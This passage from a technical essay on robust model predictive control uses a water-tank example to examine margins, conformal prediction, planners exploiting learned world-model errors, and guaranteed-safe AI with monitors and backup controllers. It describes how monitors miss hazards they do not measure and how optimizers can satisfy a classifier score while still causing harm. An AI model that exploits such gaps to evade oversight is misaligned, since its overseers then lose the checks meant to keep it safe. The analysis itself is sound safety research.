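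Brekelmans and colleagues dispute part of this analysis. Because Eysenbach and Levine used entropy without a reference policy, the original reward isn't among those the adversary can choose, and a stronger entropy bonus can appear to make a policy less robust. Measuring the KL divergence from a uniform policy removes both oddities and gives the same optimal policy, so the disagreement is only about what the guarantee covers.

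*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) shows the limits of this protection most clearly. It proves that a penalty on the policy alone corresponds to uncertainty about the reward, with the dynamics known. If the vector of reward errors across the actions in a state has length at most r, the penalty is r × ‖π‖, where ‖π‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities. The penalty is r for a policy that always takes the same action and r/2 for one that chooses equally among four actions.

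Uncertain dynamics require a second penalty:

p × γ × ‖v‖ × ‖π‖

Here p is the possible size of the transition errors, γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and ‖v‖ measures the size of the state values. The values matter because a wrong transition changes where the system goes next, and therefore every later reward. A regularizer that depends only on the policy can't account for this.

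With both penalties, the algorithm no longer has to search for the worst model at each step. On a maze of 25 squares, it calculated the same robust values as a conventional method in 0.02 seconds instead of 54.8. But the proof that it converges allows only small transition errors when the agent looks far ahead. With 25 states and a discount factor of 0.99, p can be at most about 0.002.

More recent work in control also combines the two uses of KL divergence. *Exploratory Randomization for Discrete-Time Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian (LEQG) Problem* (2025) studies a linear regulator with an exponential cost and randomized inputs. It converts the problem into a game without risk sensitivity, in which a single KL penalty covers both the change of model and the randomization. *Risk-Sensitive Investment Management via Free Energy-Entropy Duality* (2026) uses the same duality to choose investment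 portfolios whose performance is measured against a benchmark.

### Two different errors

Soft optimization and robust control share formulas but guard against different errors, and in the tank example neither can replace the other. With Gaussian disturbances and a feedback gain of 0.5, the agent with a KL penalty weight of 0.1 m overflows the tank in about 26% of steps. Raising the weight brings its overflow rate closer to the operators' 4.6%, but never below it. A risk-sensitive controller can make overflows much rarer by lowering its set-point, but it still chooses a single set-point, so it has no protection if the tank wall vibrates at that level.

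The separation isn't complete, because for a single decision a wrong forecast can act like a penalty missing from the score. A set-point near the rim is then worth less than its score. Randomness also helped Eysenbach and Levine's robot cope with a change in the dynamics, because some of its usual routes avoided the barrier. Randomness helps the tank much less, because the highest-scoring set-points are all close to the rim.

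A designer who uses both kinds of protection has to choose the strength of each separately. Measurements of the disturbances can guide the choice of ε or λ, but choosing q or β requires some idea of how much harm the objective leaves out. *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* argues that it is still better to assume an adversary with limited power than to assign probabilities to possible objectives, since those probabilities may be wrong too. A reader replied that describing the right class of adversaries may be no easier than describing the right class of objectives. The essay also notes that a quantilizer's setting comes without clear guidance on how much optimization is safe. The designer therefore has no rule for when to stop lowering q, even if scores keep improving.

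## What remains of the guarantees when the error bound is wrong or learned from data?

Every guarantee so far requires the designer to describe the disturbance in advance. For the tank, the description was either a bound of 0.2 m or a standard deviation of 0.1 m. In practice, engineers estimate such numbers from records, and the estimate may be too small. The model may also leave out an effect that no bound on w describes, such as a delay.

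### Three failures in the tank

If the disturbances reach 0.3 m instead of 0.2 m, then with a feedback gain of 0.5 they can build up an error of 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 m. At the set-point of 9.6 m, the level can reach 10.2 m, and two upward disturbances of 0.3 m in a row are enough to make the tank overflow.

Next, suppose the disturbances are Gaussian but twice as large as the engineer assumed. Each margin then covers only half as many standard deviations:

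| Promised overflow rate | Actual rate if the noise is twice as large | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 4 times |
| 1% | 12% | 12 times |
| 0.1% | 6% | 61 times |

The strictest promises degrade most because they depend on the far tail of the distribution, where the probability changes fastest.

Finally, suppose every disturbance stays within 0.2 m, but the correction rule uses level readings that are one step old. The error then follows

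next error = error − 0.5 × previous error + w

The loop is still stable, but each correction arrives late and continues after the error has changed direction. Three upward disturbances in a row now produce an error of 0.5 m, and a sequence that alternates in time with the loop's oscillation can raise it to 0.67 m. The level can therefore reach 10.27 m, which is worse than when the disturbances were 50% too large. An engineer who checked only the disturbances would find nothing wrong, since they are all within the bound.

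### What degrades gracefully

In all three cases the promise about the rim fails, but the level stays near its target. Control theorists describe this with *input-to-state stability*. A system has this property if its error is never larger than the sum of two terms, one that depends on the initial error and dies away, and one that depends on the largest disturbance so far and shrinks to zero with it. For the tank with timely readings,

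size of error after k steps ≤ 0.5ᵏ × initial error + 2 × largest disturbance

The formula doesn't include the designer's bound of 0.2 m, so it holds even if that bound is wrong. A small mistake in the bound causes a small breach. Disturbances of 0.21 m can raise the level to 10.02 m, and disturbances of 0.3 m can raise it to 10.2 m.

This is reassuring if a small breach does little harm, but much less so if a weak seam fails the first time the level passes 10 m.

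The property can also fail when the disturbance is large enough. If the pumps can change the level by at most 0.3 m per step, they can cancel a steady inflow of 0.3 m per step. With a steady inflow of 0.35 m per step, the level rises by 5 cm every step for as long as the inflow lasts.

Recursive feasibility can't weaken gradually like this, because a planning problem either has a solution or doesn't. Engineers therefore often soften the limits, letting the plan exceed a limit by an amount called the *slack* and subtracting a penalty for it from the objective. In the earlier storm, the chance constraint required a planned level of at most 9.77 m, but the pumps could get the level no lower than 9.9 m. The softened problem plans for 9.9 m, with a slack of 0.13 m, and for 9.77 m one step later.

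The penalty has to be large enough that the controller uses slack only when it has no alternative. If a metre of water is worth 1 unit per step, the penalty for a metre of slack must be more than 1. With a penalty of 0.5, the controller gains by exceeding the limit all the time. Even with the right penalty, the controller has a plan at every step, but the plan is no longer guaranteed to respect the limit.

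### Folding missing dynamics into the bound

Input-to-state stability gives some protection against delays and other unmodeled dynamics, but it doesn't show how much the system can tolerate. Falugi and Mayne (2011), in *Tube-based model predictive control for nonlinear systems with unstructured uncertainty*, propose a controller designed to tolerate a specified amount of unmodeled dynamics.

They treat the missing dynamics as a separate system that receives some signal from the plant and returns a disturbance. The designer doesn't need its equations, but must know how large a disturbance it can return for a given size of signal. The method then has three steps:

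1. Choose a bound c on the returned disturbance.
2. Work out how large the signal can be without the disturbance exceeding c, and add this as a new constraint.
3. Design a tube for disturbances of up to c that also respects the new constraint.

The argument is circular but consistent. The disturbance stays within c as long as the signal stays within its limit, and the tube keeps the signal within its limit as long as the disturbance stays within c. A smaller c shrinks the tube but tightens the constraint on the signal.

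The tank's delayed readings can serve as an example. A late correction differs from a timely one by half of the last change in the error. If the error never exceeds E, that change is at most 0.2 + 0.5E, so the delay acts like an extra disturbance of up to 0.1 + 0.25E. The margin must equal twice the total disturbance:

E = 2 × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.25E)

The solution is E = 1.2 m, which gives a set-point of 8.8 m. This margin keeps the tank safe, but the exact calculation showed that 0.67 m would have been enough. Treating the delay as an arbitrary disturbance ignores that it always responds to the error in the same way. With a cruder estimate, in which the error can change by 2E in one step, the equation has no solution and the method finds no safe set-point.

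Falugi and Mayne tested their design in a simulation of a solar power plant, where a pump controls the flow of fluid through the collectors. The model leaves out some fast effects of the power station on the returning fluid. To keep the resulting disturbance within its bound, they raised the minimum flow from 0.8 to 3 units. Part of the remaining range is reserved for corrections, so the plan may use only flows between 3.4 and 7, half the width of the pump's original range of 0.8 to 8.

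They also say that calculating the tube exactly for such a nonlinear system is virtually impossible. Instead, they suggest simulating many starting states, targets and disturbances, then tightening or loosening the limits until the results are acceptable. They acknowledge that this can't ensure the real system always respects its constraints.

### Margins from samples

Scenario methods don't need a bound or a distribution. The designer collects examples of the disturbance and requires the plan to stay within its limits for all of them. Suppose the tank's engineer has 99 independent records of the steady error and sets the margin to the largest of them. A new error is as likely as any of the others to be the largest of the 100, so it has a 1% chance of exceeding the margin.

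That figure is an average over all the sets of 99 records the engineer might have collected. For any one set, there is a 37% chance that the true overflow rate is above 1%, and a 14% chance that it is above 2%. To be 99% sure that the true rate is at most 1%, the engineer needs 459 records.

A plan with more free variables can fit the samples more closely, so it needs more samples. For a convex problem with d free variables and N samples, the average violation probability is at most d ÷ (N + 1). A plan with ten free variables therefore needs 999 samples to guarantee an average of at most 1%.

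In *A Scenario-based Approach to Robust Control Design*, Crespo, Slagel and Kenny (2024) tuned a nine-parameter controller for 100 sampled versions of an uncertain mechanical system. One design met every requirement for all 100, but it fit the samples so closely that one version had no margin, and an arbitrarily small change to that version would cause a failure. The plain MPC controller also left no margin when it filled the tank to the rim.

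Letting the optimizer ignore the four most difficult versions lowered the objective value by 48%. For a third design, Crespo and colleagues surrounded each version with a small region of nearby ones and tested five points in each region. That controller handled every region in full, although it came closer to failure elsewhere. The problem is not convex, so the formula above doesn't apply, and the results give no guarantee for a 101st version.

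### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* applies the same counting argument to any measure of error, without requiring a convex problem. It assumes that the new error and the recorded ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that they are equally likely to have occurred in any order. Independent draws from any single distribution are exchangeable.

Vogel, Carron and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems*, use it to cover a whole run. They start from recorded disturbance sequences, each as long as the run, and calculate the error that each would produce. The method then works as follows:

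1. Use some of the sequences to estimate the mean and spread of the error at each step.
2. For each remaining sequence, find the step at which the error is furthest from the mean, measured in units of that step's spread, and record this as its score.
3. Sort the scores. With 199 of them and an allowed failure rate of 5%, take the 190th smallest.
4. Set the margin at every step to that many units of spread.

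A new run then has at least a 95% probability of staying within its margins at every step. The disturbances can be correlated over time, since the method compares whole runs. It also doesn't divide the risk among the steps, which would usually make the margins too large. Vogel and colleagues combine these margins with indirect feedback, so the planning problem always has a solution after the first step.

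As with the scenario example, the 95% is an average over possible sets of records. Using a somewhat higher score gives a guarantee that holds with high confidence for the particular set the designer has. The method also assumes that the designer knows the matrices A and B exactly.

Stricter guarantees need more data. An allowed failure rate of 5% requires at least 19 scores, 1% requires 99 and 0.1% requires 999. With fewer scores, the calculated margin is infinite, which correctly indicates that there is too little data to support the guarantee. A Gaussian formula gives a finite margin from any number of records.

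### Gaussian processes and shrinking sets

The Gaussian process in Hewing and colleagues' racing controllers gives a predicted value and a standard deviation even for states the system has never visited. A theorem can turn these into an error bound that holds everywhere with high probability, keeping the true function within a fixed multiple of the standard deviation of the predicted value. The theorem requires the designer to know the size of the measurement noise and a limit on how irregular the function can be.

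Suppose the tank has an unknown inflow that depends on its level. Before any data, the engineer gives this inflow a standard deviation of 0.1 m at every level, and then measures it exactly at 9.5 m. The remaining uncertainty at 9.9 m depends on the *length scale*, the distance over which the engineer expects the inflow to change. With a length scale of 0.2 m, the standard deviation at 9.9 m is still 0.099 m. With a length scale of 1 m, it falls to 0.038 m. If the initial standard deviation and length scale are fixed, the measured value does not affect the calculated uncertainty, however surprising it is. An old crack that lets in water only above 9.8 m would violate the assumption that inflow varies smoothly with level, but the calculated standard deviation would not reflect this.

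Adaptive methods keep a set of all the models that agree with the data so far. Suppose the pumps move m times as much water as the engineer's model assumes, and disturbances change the level by at most 0.2 meters. The controller applies an input of 1 meter and the level rises by 1.1 meters, so m must lie between 0.9 and 1.3. It then applies an input of −1 meter and the level falls by 0.9 meters, so m must also lie between 0.7 and 1.1. Together, these measurements show that m is between 0.9 and 1.1. New measurements can shrink this range but never widen it, and the controller can reduce its margins as the range shrinks.

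The method depends entirely on the bound of 0.2 metres being correct. If the true m is 1 and the first disturbance was 0.3 metres, the level rises by 1.3 metres and the first range becomes 1.1 to 1.5. The second range is still 0.7 to 1.1. The only value in both is 1.1, so the controller treats m as exactly 1.1 when it is 1. A later measurement may rule out 1.1 too, which would at least show that some assumption was false.

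*Stochastic Data-driven Predictive Control of Linear Systems with Sub-Gaussian Disturbances* notes that designers can derive bounds on a model's parameters from bounds on the disturbances in its data. If the disturbances are unbounded, designers can instead use a set that contains the true parameters with high probability. Either way, the result depends on an assumption about the disturbances that the designer still has to supply.

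Some methods treat modelling error and random disturbances separately. Zhong, del Rio-Chanona and Petsagkourakis (2025), in *Data-Driven Koopman MPC Using Mixed Stochastic-Deterministic Tubes*, learn a linear model of a nonlinear system in a larger set of variables. One tube covers the worst modelling error, and another covers random disturbances with a chosen probability. The controller therefore doesn't have to plan for the worst case of both, and in a simulated mass-spring system it was less conservative than an earlier robust design. The method assumes that the disturbances are bounded and independent, with the same distribution at every step, and that the real dynamics don't change too sharply between nearby states.

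### When the controller produces its own data

A controller's own records can be a poor basis for modeling the system it controls. *Reticulating Splines* explains in a footnote that if a fixed feedback rule chooses every input, the data show only how the system and the rule behave together.

In the tank, the records might show that with a gain of 0.5, each error halves by the next step, apart from disturbances. This fits the true model, in which an uncorrected error stays the same and the pumps have strength 1, since 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. It fits equally well if an uncorrected error doubles and the pumps have strength 3, since 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5. More data of this kind cannot distinguish the two models. But if the engineer raises the gain to 1, an error disappears in one step under the true model, while under the other it changes sign at every step and never shrinks. The engineer can tell the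 models apart by varying the inputs independently of the errors, but this disturbs a system that people may be relying on.

Changing the controller can also change the errors. Suppose the pumps are 10% stronger than modelled. If human operators adjust the level by about 0.2 m at a time, the recorded errors are about 0.02 m. An optimizer that makes changes of 1 m causes errors of 0.1 m. The old and new errors are not exchangeable, so the conformal guarantee doesn't apply.

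The problem is worse when the surroundings react to the controller. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes a "chicken-and-egg" problem in which a robot needs data on how a pedestrian moves before it can choose a safety distance, but the pedestrian moves differently once the robot keeps that distance. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this an endogenous distribution shift. They alternate between collecting data and updating the margin, and give conditions under which the process settles.

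A version of the tank illustrates such a condition. Suppose the pumps are up to 10% stronger or weaker than modelled and the controller only corrects errors. A margin of 0.4 m allows corrections of up to 0.2 m, which can add 0.02 m to the disturbance. The margin must then grow to 0.44 m, which allows slightly larger corrections. Each increase is a tenth of the previous one, so the margin settles at 0.444 m. If each increase were larger than the one before, the margin would never settle.

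An engineer can also allow for a limited shift in advance. If no event's probability changes by more than r between the records and the real run, a margin designed for a failure rate of ε fails with a probability of at most ε + r. An engineer who wants a failure rate of at most 1% and expects a shift of at most 0.5 percentage points can design for 0.5%. If the shift may be a full percentage point, the engineer would have to design for 0%, and this calculation gives no finite margin. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses a robust form of conformal prediction for the same purpose, because the original calibration data can't simply be reused after a shift.

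### Why planners find the model's mistakes

Even with a fixed environment and plenty of data, a planner that searches a learned model is still subject to the optimizer's curse.

A margin calibrated for individual plans can fail much more often when a planner chooses among many. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of being too optimistic by more than the margin about any plan chosen without regard to its error. If a planner compares 100 equally good plans with independent errors, it picks the one with the most optimistic error, and the chance that this error exceeds the margin is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

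*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured the effect in *latent world models*, neural networks that compress camera images into lists of numbers, called latent states, and predict how the numbers change with each action. Given an image of the goal, the planner looks for actions whose predicted outcome is closest to it. It tries 300 action sequences, keeps the best 30, generates new sequences similar to those, and repeats the process 30 times.

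Tian and colleagues tested a planner on a task in which an agent had to pass through a door in a wall. After every round of the search, they carried out the planner's current plan without replanning. Over 148 problems, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout. At round 30, the planner failed on 52% of the problems it had solved at some earlier round.

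The cause in this task was an error in the training data. The stored positions showed the agent moving half as far as it did in the images, so the model underestimated the effect of large actions. An ordinary test of prediction accuracy did not reveal this mistake, but the planner found plans that relied on it. After further training on corrected positions, the success rate after 30 rounds rose to 82%.

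Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. Replanning helped the standard planner, which solved 88% of the wall problems when the agent could make a second plan and each search stopped after 10 rounds.

In this case, searching less hard makes a controller more reliable. Suboptimal MPC gained no such robustness from stopping early, but its analysis covered small disturbances rather than a model with large errors that a search could find. The best stopping point depends on the task and can't be determined from the predicted cost. Finding it requires carrying out plans from different rounds and counting the failures.

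### Penalties for uncertainty

The usual defence is to make the planner avoid predictions that the model can't support. It maximizes

predicted return − λ × estimated uncertainty

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the uncertainty, designers often train several networks on the same data and measure how much their predictions differ. Such a group of networks is called an *ensemble*. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) use an ensemble that predicts the long-term value of each state, because a planner may otherwise overestimate the value of actions that are missing from the data.

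Like a margin, the penalty can reduce predicted performance. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reports an experiment with a learned model of a four-legged robot. Without the penalty, the model predicted a higher reward, but training visited more uncertain states. A stronger penalty lowered the predicted reward and brought it closer to the reward in a separate simulation.

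The method fails if the networks agree on a wrong answer. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) describes how this can happen in some latent models. Long predictions tend to drift towards familiar latent states, whatever the real system would do. The networks agree about familiar states, so their disagreement shrinks while the prediction gets worse. If those familiar states also have high rewards, the planner overestimates its return.

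Planning with an ensemble can even work worse than planning with a single network that predicts less accurately. In *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), a simulated robot had to cross an area with 12 obstacles. An ensemble of three networks had a mean squared prediction error of 0.90, compared with 1.47 for a single network, but the robot collided in 38% of runs with the ensemble and 14% with the single network. Average accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a model is accurate for the plans a planner will choose.

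On the wall task, Tian and colleagues penalized disagreement among five networks, which raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39% to 61%. They also trained a small network to estimate, from two successive predicted states, the total movement that would lead from one to the other. The planner added a penalty if this estimate differed from the movement in the plan. With this check instead, the success rate rose to 76%, close to the result with corrected training data, and planning took at most 3.1% longer. The check did not help planners that had few such failures to begin with, and in some of those cases the success rate was lower with it.

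A model's past errors are a more direct measure of its uncertainty. In *EMPIRIC* (2026), a robot planner had to release balloons without bursting them on the ceiling. In one run, a version without explicit uncertainty relied on a prediction that a balloon would stop 15 mm below the ceiling, even though earlier balloons had overshot by more than that. The full system used its past errors to reject a release with a similarly small margin. It succeeded in all five runs, compared with three out of five for the version without explicit uncertainty, though five runs are too few to measure the size of the benefit.

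*When World Models Lie* (2026) presents a method that also updates its error estimates while the robot is running, and plans for the worst outcome those estimates allow. The method improved safety in simulation and on real hardware, but it has no formal guarantee because it can react to an error only after making it.

### Constraints inside a learned model

A high enough reward can outweigh any penalty for uncertainty, but it cannot override a constraint. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) builds a tube in the latent space of a world model. Conformal prediction gives the size of the prediction error, which can vary with the state and the action. The planner must keep the whole tube away from states that a second network classes as unsafe, and must also stay in a region that resembles the calibration data.

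The guarantee still assumes that errors during operation are exchangeable with the recorded ones. Nath and colleagues support this assumption by collecting data from runs with many random starts and goals. Staying near familiar states reduces the risk that a plan exploits the model, but it doesn't restore exchangeability, because the planner still uses the model's predictions to select actions.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, treat high uncertainty as a kind of failure. They show why with a simulated car that must avoid two regions, one of which it never enters in the training data. When the world model simulates driving into that region, it predicts that the car will suddenly reappear in a safe place outside it. A planner relying on this prediction would classify the route as safe. Seo and colleagues'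 filter overrides any action that would lead to a known failure or to a state where an ensemble's disagreement exceeds a threshold.

Conformal prediction sets the filter's threshold, but the resulting guarantee covers only false alarms. If a situation resembles the calibration data, the filter accepts it as familiar with at least the chosen probability. The method guarantees no minimum probability of rejecting an unfamiliar situation, because the calibration data contain no such situations.

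Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, measured what a safety margin achieves in a learned model. A simulated robot had to reach a series of goals without touching any hazards. One network predicted its distance from the nearest hazard, and the planner had to keep this distance above a chosen margin at every step. It also had to approach the margin gradually. The constraint was soft, so the planner could break it at a high penalty. Each setting had 30 runs, and a run ended at the first violation:

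| Margin | Violations, easier task | Violations, harder task |
|---|---|---|
| none | 57% | 37% |
| 0.2 m | between the values above and below | 13% |
| 0.5 m | 7% | 43% |

On the easier task, the larger margin made the robot safer but reduced its average return from a peak of 1.9 to 0.6. On the harder task, which had more obstacles, a margin of 0.5 m made the robot less safe than no margin. The planner often had no acceptable plan nearby, and on 26% of steps it chose one that still broke the constraint, which never happened without a margin.

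At least 93% of the violations by Younger's robot followed a plan that its model had predicted would break the constraint. The training data probably helped the model predict violations, since they included many. But the controller had no fallback for such cases, so it carried out the plan anyway.

Theory has not yet caught up with the use of learned controllers. In the abstract of the plenary lecture *Some Fundamental Limitations of Learning for Dynamics and Control*, Ozay (2026) writes that the understanding of when learning in control is hard or impossible "is lagging". Even for linear systems, learning to stabilize an unknown system can require a lot of data.

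## Which guarantees survive in an open-ended world model?

An AI system that acts in the world at large has an open-ended world model, with no fixed, complete list of states, disturbances and hazards. The model will lack many variables that nobody records, and more data won't supply them, although it can correct wrong numbers in the model. All of MPC's guarantees weaken without a complete list, some much more than others.

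### Why a wider tube can't cover a missing hazard

Keeping a larger margin to allow for an incomplete model can make things worse in the tank. Suppose the controller's designer doesn't know that the town's fire hydrants draw on the tank and lose pressure when the level falls below 9 m. At the usual set-point of 9.6 m, the level never falls below 9.2 m, so the hydrants work. A more cautious designer doubles the disturbance bound to 0.4 m, which lowers the set-point to 9.2 m. Even if the real disturbances never exceed 0.2 m, the level can now fall to 8.8 m, where the hydrants lose pressure.

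Some hazards don't depend on the water level. If a toxic chemical leaks into the inflow, the water is as dangerous at 5 m as at 9.6 m, so no set-point protects the town from it.

The tube theorem guarantees that the level x stays within the set X of allowed levels. Safety also depends on the chemical's concentration y, but widening the tube only restricts the planned x to a smaller range. This helps if the danger rises with the level, as it does with a weak seam. Someone who hasn't thought of the hazard can't tell whether extra margin will reduce it, increase it or leave it unchanged.

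Falugi and Mayne's method of treating missing dynamics as a disturbance doesn't solve this problem, because it covers only the effects that missing dynamics have on variables in the model. Contaminated water raises the level exactly as clean water does, so even a perfect record of the disturbance w would not reveal the chemical.

The designer could represent complete ignorance of y by adding it to the state and letting it take any value at every step. But then no plan satisfies a limit on y, and the controller can't start. A usable guarantee requires specific knowledge of the hazard, such as where the chemical comes from, how fast it can build up and which valve shuts it out. Even a perfect model of physics would leave such gaps. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells that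 physics alone doesn't determine.

### Constraint satisfaction

The guarantee that a system stays within its limits assumes a complete state and measurable limits. If the state is incomplete, the guarantee still covers the hazards in the model, as long as the disturbances stay within their bound. The proof for each step uses only the disturbances up to that step. So if the first disturbance above 0.2 m occurs at step 500, the tank is still guaranteed not to have overflowed in the first 499 steps.

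Measurable limits, such as the height of a tank's rim, are harder to define in an open-ended world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A designer can substitute something measurable, such as a score from a trained classifier, but the guarantee then covers only the score. A strong optimizer may find advice that scores well and still does harm.

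### Recursive feasibility

Recursive feasibility depends on the terminal set, a set of states in which a simple controller can keep the system safe forever. An open-ended task may have no such set. Switching off, the usual suggestion, isn't always safe. A self-driving car in traffic can't safely lose its controller, and an AI system halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database might do more damage by stopping than by finishing.

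The guarantee that survives is time-limited. Designers may be able to verify a plan for the next N steps that ends in a state where people can take over. After one step, N − 1 verified steps are left. If the system can't find and verify an extension, people have only the remaining verified steps in which to intervene.

### Stability

Stability proofs usually treat disturbances as independent of what the controller does. People and other AI systems respond to it. Suppose farmers upstream watch the tank and change their own releases in response, so that the disturbance can be as large as 0.2 m plus a fraction g of the largest error E. With a gain of 0.5, the error bound must satisfy

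E = 2 × (0.2 + gE), so E = 0.4 ÷ (1 − 2g)

If g is 0.1, the error can reach 0.5 m instead of 0.4 m. If g is 0.4, it can reach 2 m, and from 0.5 upwards the calculation gives no bound. Control engineers call the requirement that g stay below such a threshold a small-gain condition. With it, stability can be guaranteed even in an environment that reacts, provided that somebody can limit how strongly it reacts. This is plausible for farmers with a few sluices, but nobody has a trustworthy value of g for people who learn over the years how a system behaves, or who attack it on purpose.

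A stability guarantee also requires a target for the system to return to. An assistant that does research or runs a business has no equivalent of 9.6 m, so a designer can at most hope to prove that certain measured quantities, such as its spending or use of computing power, stay bounded.

### Violation probability

A stated probability of failure requires either a known distribution of disturbances or representative samples. Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for doubt about the model itself. If the model is wrong at each step with probability at most ε, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it over n steps in the real world with probability at least

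(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.1%, the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ is 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. This bound requires ε to hold at every step given that the model has been right so far. If ε holds at each step only unconditionally, the bound is 1 − nε, which is slightly lower for 100 steps and zero for 1,000.

Once doubts about the model are included, they dominate the risk estimate. Suppose a proof puts the risk of a disaster at one in a million, but the engineers think there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. The total risk may then be as high as about 1%, and a better proof that put the risk at one in a billion would hardly change it. The 1% is itself a judgement, because nobody has a representative sample of the things that models leave out.

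Replacing judgement with testing is slow. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This overstates the evidence, because a vehicle with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. At 95% confidence, the record supports only a rate below about three per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues add that even this kind of inference can stop being valid if human drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them.

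### Bounded performance loss

With a margin of 0.4 m, the tank's operator gives up at most 0.4 m of water compared with the best plan under the nominal model. This bound assumes a complete list of options and a known value for water. In an open-ended model, the best plan may be one that nobody has listed, so nobody can calculate an upper limit on the true loss. A bound on the lost score also doesn't limit the real loss if the objective is wrong.

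A designer can still compare the system with an existing alternative, such as the current method or doing nothing. The comparison measures the difference on the cases tested and has little in common with the original bound.

| Guarantee | Assumption under strain | What designers can still prove | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | complete state, measurable limits | modelled limits hold until a disturbance exceeds its bound | survives for listed hazards |
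| Recursive feasibility | known fallback that is safe forever | a safe plan exists for the next N steps | survives for a limited time |
| Stability | environment that doesn't adapt | modelled quantities stay bounded if the environment reacts weakly | survives if someone can bound the reaction |
| Violation probability | bounded or representative disturbances | risk within the model, plus the chance that the model is wrong | survives, but the number rests largely on judgement |
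| Bounded performance loss | complete list of options, known values | difference from an existing baseline | mostly lost |

### Guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, think conditional guarantees of this kind are worth building for advanced AI, an approach they call *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three components: a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI system meets the specification in the model. The system can remain a black box because the verifier only needs evidence about its behaviour.

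They argue from the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

The most troublesome assumption is explicit in the definition. The world model should cover all potential future effects that matter to the specification, and overestimate them where feasible. This is less demanding than it sounds when the specification is narrow. For example, proving that a DNA synthesis machine won't make certain pathogens doesn't require a model of the economy.

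To relieve optimization pressure, Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able to satisfy the specification completely. The approach therefore resembles satisficing, which also permits mild plans without requiring them.

Their main technical method for handling ignorance is to combine probabilities (*Bayesian* uncertainty) with worst-case reasoning over a set of possibilities (*Knightian* uncertainty), as the Open Agency Architecture does. They suggest worst-case reasoning for human behaviour in particular, because a model that predicted people accurately would probably be too complex to inspect.

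In the tank, rain might be Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, while farmers upstream add or remove up to 0.1 m per step. With a gain of 0.5, the farmers can shift the level by at most 0.2 m. The rain requires a margin of 0.27 m for a 1% chance of overflow per step. Adding the two gives a margin of 0.47 m and a set-point of 9.53 m. The guarantee holds even if the farmers watch the level and choose the worst moment to act, so it covers an environment that adapts, as long as the 0.1 m limit is right.

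Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 0 has no model. Intermediate levels include learned simulators, causal models that experts have audited, and models that are provably sound simplifications of physics. Level 5 also has no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. No set-point for the tank could meet that standard, since some possible worlds contain a disturbance of 11 m, but claims about a system's own outputs can sometimes meet it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect designers to mix levels, for example by modeling the sensors much more strictly than the people nearby.

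### Monitors and backup policies

A guaranteed-safe system would also check its world model as it runs. If observations contradicted the model, the system would switch to a backup controller that performs worse but is safe in a wider range of situations. In a self-driving car, the main controller might have to obey a full rulebook in the situations its designers modelled, while the backup would only have to meet a smaller core of safety rules in other situations. Tube MPC has a similar division between the optimizer and the simple terminal controller, but it has no monitor that checks the model against observations.

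In the tank example, a monitor can calculate the disturbance w after each step from the old level, the input and the new level. Suppose it switches to a backup set-point of 9 m as soon as w exceeds 0.2 m. If the main set-point is 9.6 m and a disturbance of 0.3 m arrives when the level is already as high as it can be, the level reaches 10.1 m and the tank overflows before the monitor can switch. With a main set-point of 9.5 m, the same disturbance raises the level to exactly 10 m, and the monitor switches in time. The extra 0.1 m of margin is therefore enough for one disturbance above 0.2 m, provided it is no larger than 0.3 m.

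A monitor detects only errors that affect what it measures. Contaminated water produces ordinary values of w, so it does not trigger the alarm.

Another safeguard is to verify the system for a limited period, then stop it or move it to a safe mode unless people approve an extension. Shorter periods make the proofs easier, but they don't reduce the total risk by themselves. With ε = 0.1%, ten runs of 100 steps have the same 37% chance of avoiding model errors as one run of 1,000. The total risk falls only if people find and fix problems between runs.

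### Where ARIA expected the method to work

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its early thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), describes a "gatekeeper" that would let an autonomous AI system operate only within verified limits. The programme aimed to demonstrate this in at least one narrow domain and so help build international agreement to use powerful AI only with such a gatekeeper.

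The thesis is candid about which domains are suitable for an early demonstration. Two of its criteria correspond closely to the assumptions of MPC:

- The domain should be *known in principle*. Scientists should broadly agree on how it works and be able to measure it in enough detail. The difficulty should be that "there's just a lot of moving parts".
- It should be *predictable in principle*, which means that small differences in the starting conditions don't swamp the forecast.

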